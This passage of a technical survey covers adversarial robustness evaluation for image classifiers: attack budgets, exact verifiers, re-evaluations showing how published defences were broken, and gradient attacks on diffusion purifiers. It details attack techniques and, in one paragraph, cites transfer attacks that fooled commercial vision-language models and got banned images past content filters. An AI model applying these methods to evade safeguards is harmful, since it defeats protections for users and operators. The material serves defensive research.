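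The attack sets have their clearest advantage over AutoAttack in L2, where even the 4,000-query set left robust accuracy at or below AutoAttack's on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, the largest set reduced robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. In L∞, the norm that most defences are built for, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard budget. The set ties with it in four cases and beats it in one, by two images in 1,000. AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare with.

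The index is also a less neutral measure here than robust accuracy, because the pool of attacks that defines a perfect score includes every attack in the chosen set but not AutoAttack. Each AutoAttack run also reports robust accuracy at only one budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack's score is understated.

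The makeup of the L∞ set may explain part of its shortfall. At 12,000 queries, it uses 8,700 for restarts and only 100 for targeted runs, although Croce and Hein found that targeted runs were the more effective version of Auto-PGD on almost every model outside MNIST. The procedure optimises the allocation for the whole curve, which may not give the best allocation at 8/255.

### How much does AutoAttack cost?

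On the 13 held-out models, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of between 192 and 7,006 queries per image for AutoAttack, depending on the model and norm. The averages cover all test images, including those that the model already gets wrong and those that the first attack breaks within 200 passes. Melamed and colleagues, who count passes in the same way, give a maximum of 9,727, which is the number of passes for an image that survives all four attacks.

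The two counts agree well after this adjustment. On the CIFAR-10 model where Scionis and colleagues measured the highest average query count, 77.1% of images survived an L2 attack. At 9,727 queries each, these images alone bring the average to about 7,500, close to the measured 7,566. AutoAttack therefore uses few queries on weak models and many on strong ones, while a chosen set uses a fixed number. The 12,000-query sets used more queries than AutoAttack on every held-out model, so their results partly reflect extra computation. The 4,000-query L2 set used fewer than AutoAttack on all of the eight CIFAR-10 models except one, which AutoAttack broke almost completely.

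### Does the ranking of defences depend on ε?

The choice of budget affects the rankings of defences as well as attacks. Scionis and colleagues ranked their models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across those budgets. In L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

Two CIFAR-10 networks change rank as the L2 budget grows. At the standard budget of 0.5, a network trained against L∞ changes kept 71.1% robust accuracy, and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together kept 58.9%. Their accuracy curves cross at a larger budget, and beyond that point the second network is more robust. In L∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose curves cross beyond the standard budget. Many of the changes in ranking in that norm probably occur at smaller budgets, where accuracy on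 unaltered images has more influence.

The proposed Defense Optimality Index ranks defences by the area under the whole curve. It divides a model's area by that of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. In L2, the two CIFAR-10 networks score 59.5% and 60.4%, so their order reverses. The user doesn't have to choose a budget, but the index still weights budgets implicitly, because it counts robustness equally at all sizes up to the point where the imaginary model fails on every image. Someone who cares only about barely visible changes would still want the figure for a small ε.

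The choice of norm can matter even more. One CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes ranked first of 20 under L∞ attacks and 16th under L2 attacks. Another, trained against L1 changes, ranked first under L1 attacks and 16th under L∞ attacks.

### The best of a pool is not the minimum

The Attack Optimality Index compares an attack with other attacks, not with the true smallest perturbation. Suppose the true smallest perturbations in the three-image example are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A and B together would still score 1 against their own pool but only 0.33 against the true values, and researchers could not detect the difference from the pool's results.

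A larger pool of attacks helps only if the attacks fail for different reasons. Every attack in the pool used by Scionis and colleagues follows the target's gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool can't reliably evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. If a defence rounds each pixel, all seven attacks receive a zero gradient. Adding an eighth attack of the same kind wouldn't change the result, but adding a query attack or BPDA might.

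The defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* classifies images by their distance from reference points for each class, and these points depend on the network's initial prediction. A tiny change to the image can alter that prediction and move the reference points abruptly, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. The paper therefore also computes attacks on several surrogate models, including the network with its ordinary classification layer.

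The early stopping that Scionis and colleagues recommend has a related problem. They would reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already lower than an established defence's curve after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This saves computation, but both curves are upper bounds on robustness, and the established defence may look better only because the attacks in the pool work poorly against it.

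### Exact answers on small networks

For small networks, a solver can find the true minimum distortion needed to create an adversarial example. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a solver called Reluplex to check Carlini and Wagner's attack against this minimum. Given an image and a distance δ, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within δ or proves that none exists. A binary search over δ then locates the minimum to within 0.001. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and was 97% accurate on MNIST. The paper tested ten images, with each of the nine other digits as a target label, which gave 90 problems per network and norm.

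Under the L∞ distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems on the ordinary network. On those 38, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minima averaged 0.038, with an average gap per problem of 11.6%. On an adversarially trained version, Reluplex finished 81 problems. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.211 and the true minima 0.193, and the average gap per problem was again 11.6%. Carlini and colleagues take these results as support for the view that gradient attacks are close to the best possible.

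The unfinished problems make that conclusion less certain. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.063 across all 90 problems on the ordinary network, so the solver had mostly finished the cases with small perturbations. In many cases the true minimum was also 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, which the average does not show. These large failures tended to occur together. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the minima were between 21% and 47% smaller across the target digits, because for most of them the gradient first led away from the best solution.

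Random steps before the search didn't help much in such cases, but a small step towards the true minimum did. An attack with extra restarts can therefore still miss the true minimum when a different kind of search would find it.

The exact distances also allowed a test of adversarial training that doesn't depend on any attack's strength. On 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. On seven of the 35, though, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool, with minimum distances 12.8% smaller on average.

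### From solver to attack

Tjeng and colleagues gave a faster exact method in 2019. It applies to networks of ReLU units and treats each unit as a switch. Let z be a unit's input, which always lies between known bounds l and u, let a be its output, and let s be 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. The unit then satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u · s, a ≤ z − l · (1 − s)

When s = 0, these conditions force a to be 0, and when s = 1, they force a to equal z. Once every s is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard solver finds the worst perturbation exactly. The difficulty is that even 50 units have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of s values.

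*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares MIPVerify, a solver of this type, with a strong pool of attacks, using the closest adversarial example the pool found for each image. The pool's distances were on average 4.09% larger than MIPVerify's on MNIST and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. These gaps are smaller than the 11.6% for a single attack, as expected from a pool, though the networks and problems differ. The two sets of distances were strongly correlated, so a fitted line can correct the pool's estimates. The paper's dataset, UG100, contains the adversarial examples from both methods, and researchers can test new attacks on it.

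A 4% gap in distance matters only for images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is just within the budget. With a budget of ε = 0.1, an attack whose perturbations are always 4% too large misses only the images whose true minimum is between about 0.096 and 0.1.

Branch and bound avoids trying every combination of on and off units. The solver fixes a few units as on or off and computes a lower bound on the margin between the right class and a wrong one. Suppose this bound is −2 for all permitted images, 0.5 when a certain unit is off and −1.5 when it is on. No image with the unit off can fool the network, so the solver discards that half of the combinations and splits the other half further. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the approach also works for networks without ReLU units if suitable bounds can be computed.

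*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of search into an attack that works from the top down and the bottom up at once. The top-down search splits the problem into many regions, computes their bounds on a graphics processor and follows the regions with the lowest bounds, since they are the most likely to contain an adversarial example. The bottom-up search starts with images that PGD almost turned into adversarial examples. It records which units are on or off for each image, then uses an exact solver to choose new settings for only the units that differ between images.

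They applied the new attack only to images that AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each had failed to break, and that a strong verifier couldn't prove robust. The table converts their counts, out of 10,000 test images per network, into bounds on robust accuracy in L∞. They didn't run the new attack on the last two networks, where at most one image was undecided.

| Network | ε | Lower bound from proofs | Upper bound, earlier attacks | Upper bound, with branch and bound |
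|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 0.3 | 81.71% | 82.18% | 81.98% |
| MNIST 2 | 0.3 | 67.46% | 73.62% | 73.30% |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 2/255 | 47.48% | 48.99% | 48.96% |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 2/255 | 49.65% | 52.30% | 52.29% |
| CIFAR-10 3 | 2/255 | 44.35% | 53.49% | 53.43% |
| CIFAR-10 4 | 2/255 | 9.00% | 21.07% | 20.81% |
| CIFAR-10 5 | 2/255 | 50.15% | 50.15% | – |
| CIFAR-10 6 | 8/255 | 22.43% | 22.44% | – |

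The new attack broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided images. A general-purpose solver with the same one-hour limit per image broke 56, Square Attack with more queries than usual broke seven, and FAB broke none. On the second MNIST network, the new attack broke 32 images when it searched from both the top and the bottom, but only six when it searched from the top alone. Most of its successes there therefore depended on the search from the bottom, which shows that the failed gradient attacks provided useful starting points for the exact search.

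These 88 images prove that a combination of standard attacks misses some adversarial examples even when it uses a great deal of computation. But they lower robust accuracy by at most 0.32 points on any of the networks, so gradient attacks came close to the best result found there. The networks are small and most were adversarially trained, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to defences that make gradients unreliable. Zhang and colleagues recommend the attack only for images that faster methods fail to break, and only for models small enough for a verifier to handle.

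### What a certified bound adds

The lower bounds in the table limit how much further any future attack could reduce accuracy. A perfect attack could reduce the first MNIST network's accuracy by only another 0.27 points, but it might reduce the fourth CIFAR-10 network's by nearly 12.

A verifier rarely solves the whole problem exactly. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes an approach that needs less computation. It replaces the set of outputs that a network can produce within the perturbation budget with a larger, simpler set. If no point in the larger set changes the predicted class, no perturbation within the budget can either. The larger set comes from relaxing each unit. For example, a ReLU unit whose input lies between −1 and 3 outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the relaxed version allows any output from 0 to 0.75.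 This looseness adds up over many layers, so the proof may fail on an image that is robust.

A wide gap between the bounds can therefore come from a weak verifier, a weak attack or both. On the fourth CIFAR-10 network, 1,181 images remain undecided, and the results don't show how many of them have adversarial examples.

The two networks with almost no gap had been trained with certified defences, which make proofs easier. No attack at these budgets could do much better against them than those already tried. However, they classify only 60.86% and 27.07% of unaltered images correctly, and such verifiers cannot handle networks as large as those at the top of RobustBench.

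## Which published defences failed once stronger attacks were used?

A defence's claimed robust accuracy may not hold under stronger attacks unless it has been proven. Five re-evaluations between 2018 and 2024 tested 33 defences with stronger attacks, and only two of the defences kept the robustness their designers had claimed.

### Nine methods from one conference

Nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked each paper's method under the threat model that paper specified, using the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. Six methods failed completely, Defense-GAN failed in part, and two withstood the attacks.

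The table compares the designers' robust accuracy with the re-measured one. A dash means that the re-evaluation quotes no comparable figure.

| Method | Dataset and norm | Designers' figure | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 | over 60% | 0% |
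| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 | over 95% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | – | 47% |

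The input transformations were proposed as a strong defence partly because an attacker can't predict their random choices, but an attack that averages over many random draws doesn't need to predict them.

PixelDefend's 9% accuracy under BPDA is one of the better-supported figures, because Uesato and colleagues measured 10% on a smaller sample using only queries to the model. The two attacks have little in common, so they are unlikely to have failed on the same images.

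Cascade adversarial training trains a network partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier network. Its reported accuracy held up because its designers had tested it with a strong attack, but that accuracy was low. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

### Defences with adaptive tests of their own

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To check whether these tests were good enough, they picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. They used known techniques to show that all thirteen were less robust than claimed. One team of designers never replied, and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

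The thirteen defences were slightly easier to break than this suggests, since at least three of the papers contained no real adaptive test, according to the re-evaluation. The table gives the results for seven of them, all on CIFAR-10 in L∞.

| Defence | Budget | Designers' figure | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
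| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in the probabilities they assign to the wrong classes. Its designers attacked it with ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget ε. Together, these steps can move a pixel by at most ε, so a pixel that starts at random below its original value can't reach ε above it. This probably explains why, in the designers' results, PGD tended to do worse than the same attack without a random start.

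Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, using 250 steps to 10%, and attacking each image three times to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. After a few repeats, the model classified none of the images correctly.

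The Max-Mahalanobis defence needed a different loss. It gives each class a fixed centre in the network's feature space and assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre μ(i). Its designers treated the negative distances as logits and attacked the cross-entropy. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the loss was saturated. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had rescued PGD on other models, only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the cross-entropy and minimised the distance to each wrong centre directly:

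‖g(x′) − μ(i)‖²

where g(x′) is the feature vector of the altered image. This left less than 0.5% accuracy.

A better loss also defeated the detector in *The Odds are Odd*. The detector adds noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. On ordinary images, it shrinks little. The detector can catch minimum-norm attacks because they stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. It can also catch PGD, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, because much of that lead disappears under noise. *The Odds are Odd* reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks.

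Averaging PGD's gradients over the noise helped only a little, because the loss still rewarded excessive confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed to give the altered image x′ the same logits as an unaltered image x(t) from another class, by minimising ‖z(x′) − z(x(t))‖². The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier.

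The error-correcting defence failed because its apparent robustness came largely from rounding, which hid the gradients that attacks use. The defence combines many small classifiers, passes each raw score z through a sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and later takes logarithms. For a raw score of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1, so the computed slope s(1 − s) is zero. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and a logarithm during the attack and used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. These changes reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

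The attack on k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss jump erratically, estimated the loss's average slope from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the whole perturbation budget, so the copies spread well beyond any one of the loss's small plateaus. The paper describes the method as finite differences, although its formula averages gradients. The description is more plausible, since gradients taken on the plateaus don't reflect the jumps between them.

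In the asymmetrical defence, a separate detector for each class has to confirm the classification. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, but this didn't necessarily change the classification, because the correct class's score could rise too. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time and raised its detector's score above the others. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the defence's true accuracy under attack may be close to 37%.

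### Defences that adapt to each image

Some defences run an optimisation on every image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They also attacked the underlying static networks to measure how much robustness the adaptation adds. The L∞ budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

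| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static network alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (differential-equation layer) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD (pushes the image away from all classes) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
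| Purification by Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

For closed-loop control, the designers had reported 50%, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they rebuilt the defence and repeated the designers' attack.

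The first five defences all start from an adversarially trained network. None made it more robust, and four made it 1.0 to 5.5 points less robust. The smallest differences may be due to chance, since most of these tests used 1,000 images.

By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when its attack fails, which had inflated several of the original accuracy figures. SODEF's original evaluation computed perturbations on the static network and tested them on the defended one. The static network resisted most attacks, so many of the transferred images had no perturbation. In a repeat of this test, SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy. Croce and colleagues then transferred the highest-loss image from each attempt, whether or not it had fooled the static network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

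The anti-adversary defence changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already favours. Apart from rare rounding errors, this can't change the answer, so the defence, like Gradient Confusion, can only hinder attacks that rely on scores. RayS, a label-only attack, left 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence when given 10,000 queries per image. Perturbations from the static network left 63.7% accuracy in both cases.

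Score-based purification stands out because it raised an undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, though adversarial training achieves much more without the extra computation. The true accuracy may be lower than 33.7%, because the defence is so slow that the evaluators ran only ten steps of Auto-PGD, with 200 random draws per step.

### Bugs on both sides

Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at a major security conference in 2024, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), Nicholas Carlini defeated four successive versions of the code, each with a one-line change:

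1. The original code replaced the filter's gradient with that of the identity function, as BPDA does, although the filter was already differentiable. With its real gradient restored, accuracy fell to 0%.
2. The designers then added a rounding step with a slope of its own. For a scaled pixel value u, the code returned a whole number minus a small multiple of u, so the slope was negative almost everywhere and PGD took full steps in the wrong direction. With BPDA on this step, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
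3. A third version rounded to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and the apparent accuracy 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing perturbations and restored it for the final test. Accuracy was 0%.
4. The fourth version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the steps and got 4%.

The first and third results are the most reliable. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself for the second, and he only guesses at why the fourth attack worked.

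The designers accepted that the first change reduced accuracy to 0%. When Carlini criticised the original tests, they replied that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image. They had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work, and considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. He also said that the designers first described the rounding as a necessary part of the defence, then later said that the original experiments had not used it. He sent them adversarial images for the fourth version, but they did not check the images.

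The other 2024 case involved a bug in the attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a network that takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes a prediction from each of several layers. CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, and uses the third-highest result for each class as its score. A single layer therefore can't decide the outcome, but the gradient changes abruptly whenever the ranking of the layers' values changes.

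In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the published code and attacked 100 images per dataset at a perturbation size of 8/255. The attacks in the fourth to sixth rows each add something to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
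| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations from a copy that averages the layers instead | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one with Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points. The 11% was measured on only 100 images, so it is consistent with a true value between about 6% and 19%, but not with 62%.

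In the first version of this re-evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could be up to ten times too large. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues published corrected figures. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program. The defence paper had also reported 72% on CIFAR-10 for larger models. Zhang and colleagues could not test these models because they are not public.

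### Which kind of attack exposed each failure?

The table sorts the 31 failures by the change that mattered most. Many attacks combined several changes, so some assignments are a matter of judgement.

| Main change | Number | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in gradient | 9 | Thermometer encoding, input transformations, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN, HD, AID-purifier, reversal with natural supervision, closed-loop control, self-supervised purification |
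| Averaging over random draws | 5 | Stochastic activation pruning, random resizing, ME-Net, mixup inference, score-based purification |
| Different loss or goal | 7 | Local intrinsic dimensionality, *The Odds are Odd*, Max-Mahalanobis loss, error-correcting codes, asymmetrical training, generative classifiers, a detector that counts attack steps |
| Transfer from a similar model | 2 | SODEF, *Ensemble everything everywhere* |
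| Queries or wide-area slope estimates | 2 | k-winners-take-all, anti-adversary |
| Repaired bug, or an ordinary gradient attack run properly | 6 | Sabre, ensemble diversity, a mixed-precision ensemble, a Fourier-based filter, a speech detector, purification by Qian and colleagues |

Evaluators rarely had to abandon gradients altogether. They usually knew which component was interfering with the attack, and they replaced it, averaged over it or changed the loss to suit it. The six failures in the last row needed no special method. The Fourier-based filter, for example, is fully differentiable, but its designers had left it out when they attacked the classifier. Once Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the filter, the attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, about the same as for an undefended network.

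The counts also depend on which defences the evaluators chose to study. The 2022 re-evaluation examined only defences that clean images or adapt at test time, which often have steps that obstruct gradients.

### How representative are these defences?

The 2018 study comes closest to giving a failure rate, because it took every eligible paper from one conference, and seven of the nine defences failed. The thirteen defences from 2020 were not a random sample, although Tramèr and colleagues chose them before attacking them and reported every result. The evaluations of Sabre and *Ensemble everything everywhere* each began with a single striking claim. Publication bias probably also affects the record, since an evaluator who fails to break a defence has little to publish. A few specialists did most of this work, and Carlini took part in four of the five studies.

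Zhang and colleagues write that all empirical defences except those based on adversarial training eventually break. This is fair if "break" means that the defences' original claims fail, but several defences kept some robustness. For example, ME-Net's classifier kept at least 10% accuracy under attack, even without the preprocessing or adversarial training.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns small image classifiers. Attackers may not need elaborate methods against commercial vision-language models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD to compute perturbations on public image-text models, and these transferred to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial systems. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests of false identification and of getting banned images past content filters.

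### Why has adversarial training held up better?

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for adversarial training in 2018, and later attacks have done little better against strong versions of it. On leaderboard models, for example, the best attack combination from Xie and colleagues barely improved on AutoAttack, whereas the defences above often lost tens of points of accuracy. Researchers test new attacks on adversarially trained networks more than on any others, so a lack of testing can't explain the difference.

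A more likely explanation is that adversarial training does not change the network's structure. It adds no rounding, randomness or inner loop, so the gradient usually remains useful to an attacker, and the designers' own test is already fairly strong.

Defences that add components to a network have a much worse record, even when the network is already robust. None of the five test-time defences built on robust networks improved robustness, and neither did MeanSparse on RobustBench.

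Adversarial training's good record depends on using a strong attack during training. Thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and ME-Net all interfered with the attack that generated the training examples, and each ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarially trained spiking networks have a similar problem because they usually learn from weak attacks.

A badly trained baseline can also make a new defence look good. In the Sabre paper, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against an adversarially trained MNIST network at a perturbation budget of 0.3, but Carlini puts the correct figure at about 11%. Sabre's designers replied that they had trained the network with seven PGD steps instead of 40.

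## Do defences that clean the image with a diffusion model hold up?

In the 2022 re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues, score-based purification was the only defence that gave an undefended network much robustness. A similar method called DiffPure soon appeared far stronger. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) placed it in front of an ordinary classifier and reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10. Later attacks greatly lowered that figure, and researchers disagree about how much of the remaining protection is real.

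### How purification works

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images. DiffPure uses one as follows:

1. Mix the input x with Gaussian noise ε, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. A smaller α means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards in many short steps. Each step removes a little noise and usually adds a smaller amount of new noise.
3. Classify the resulting image.

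The added noise is meant to hide the perturbation, and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking image. The noise schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 over 100 steps. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. On that scale, a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes 0.06, so the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation. Much more noise would also erase the object in the image.

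The purifier draws new noise on every run, so its gradients are stochastic. The attacker also has to differentiate through dozens or hundreds of evaluations of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every evaluation in memory, so Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB.

### Four ways to get a gradient

The option that takes the least compute is BPDA with the identity, which treats the defence's derivative as the identity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works better on blurring or JPEG compression than on diffusion purifiers because purifiers change even clean images substantially. A large change alone would not spoil the approximation, since adding a fixed pattern to every image also has the identity as its derivative. Liu and Wei (2025) give a more precise reason in *Demystifying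 Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They found that a diffusion purifier shrinks most small perturbations but largely preserves changes that lead towards other natural images. The identity gives the attacker no information about which changes will survive.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the denoising as a continuous path described by a differential equation. The attacker stores only the end of the path, then solves a second equation backwards in time to reconstruct the path and carry the gradient along it, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors in the solver can make it inaccurate.

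A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. Lee and Kim use this to build a surrogate process with fewer steps, five in many of their experiments. They differentiate directly through the surrogate and test the resulting images on the full purifier.

Exact backpropagation can fit in memory if the attacker stores only the image after each denoising step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. This technique, called checkpointing, takes a lot of computation. An attack with 200 steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw needs 800,000 forward and 400,000 backward passes for each image. The same attack with a five-step surrogate needs 20,000 of each. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) provides software for the exact version.

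Lee and Kim measured the first three accuracies in the table for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The last accuracy is for diffusion purifiers more generally, and an image counts as broken if any of several purified copies is misclassified, so it isn't directly comparable with the first three.

| Gradient | What the attacker approximates | Memory for the purifier | Robust accuracy |
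|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | The purifier's whole derivative | None | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | The path, through a numerical solver | Constant | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | Many steps by a few | All steps of the short version | 46.84% |
| Exact backpropagation | Nothing | One step plus the stored images | Below 17.19% |

Lee and Kim attacked SODEF using gradients from the adjoint method and from exact backpropagation. Croce and colleagues had already found that SODEF made its underlying network slightly less robust. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with exact backpropagation, so the adjoint method had made SODEF look more robust than it was.

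BPDA can also hide large differences between defences. A purifier called GDMP steers the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without steering, then with steering based on each of two similarity measures. Under BPDA, the three versions kept 75.23%, 75.59% and 74.02% accuracy respectively. Under PGD with the surrogate process, they kept 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88%, as the steering helped to preserve the perturbation.

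PGD with averaged gradients was also stronger than AutoAttack against DiffPure. With surrogate gradients, it left DiffPure with 46.84% accuracy, compared with 63.60% for AutoAttack. When DiffPure was used with a larger classifier, Lee and Kim's attack left 51.13% accuracy, which *ADBM* later reduced to 45.83%. Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy, as adding other test-time defences had. One such classifier kept 69.03% accuracy alone and 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 steps of noise.

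### Mistakes in the exact gradient

Kassis and colleagues examined the checkpointing code in earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and found faults in all of it. One fault came from a common software library that rounds the time of each denoising step. If the recomputation ignores the rounding, the attacker computes gradients at slightly different times from those the purifier used. A second fault affects purifiers such as GDMP that use the original input throughout the denoising. The input then affects the result along many direct paths, but the earlier code followed only the path through the noisy image.

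Earlier attacks had also averaged over only a few random draws because they ran the draws one after another. Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel, using up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. With these fixes, plain AutoAttack did significantly better than the earlier attacks, even when the researchers tested each altered image on only one draw.

Kassis and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. One adds a loss at each denoising step. The other comes from *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024). They argue that averaging gradients over all draws can produce an attack direction that suits none of them, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues report that both refinements made the attack weaker once the gradients were correct. If so, faulty gradients may have been the larger problem in the earlier tests.

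Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They describe the attack as changing the diffusion model's weights so that it produces adversarial images, but the weights stay fixed and only the network's outputs change with its input. The theorem shows that the gradient accounts for the purifier's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that an effective perturbation exists within the budget.

### One random draw or many?

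Most early studies purified the final image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. Kassis and colleagues call this statistically invalid. They are right that one purification is weak evidence of how often a particular image would fool the defence, but the errors largely cancel over a test set. With 512 images, the standard error is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so the method gives a fair estimate of accuracy when an attacker has only one try.

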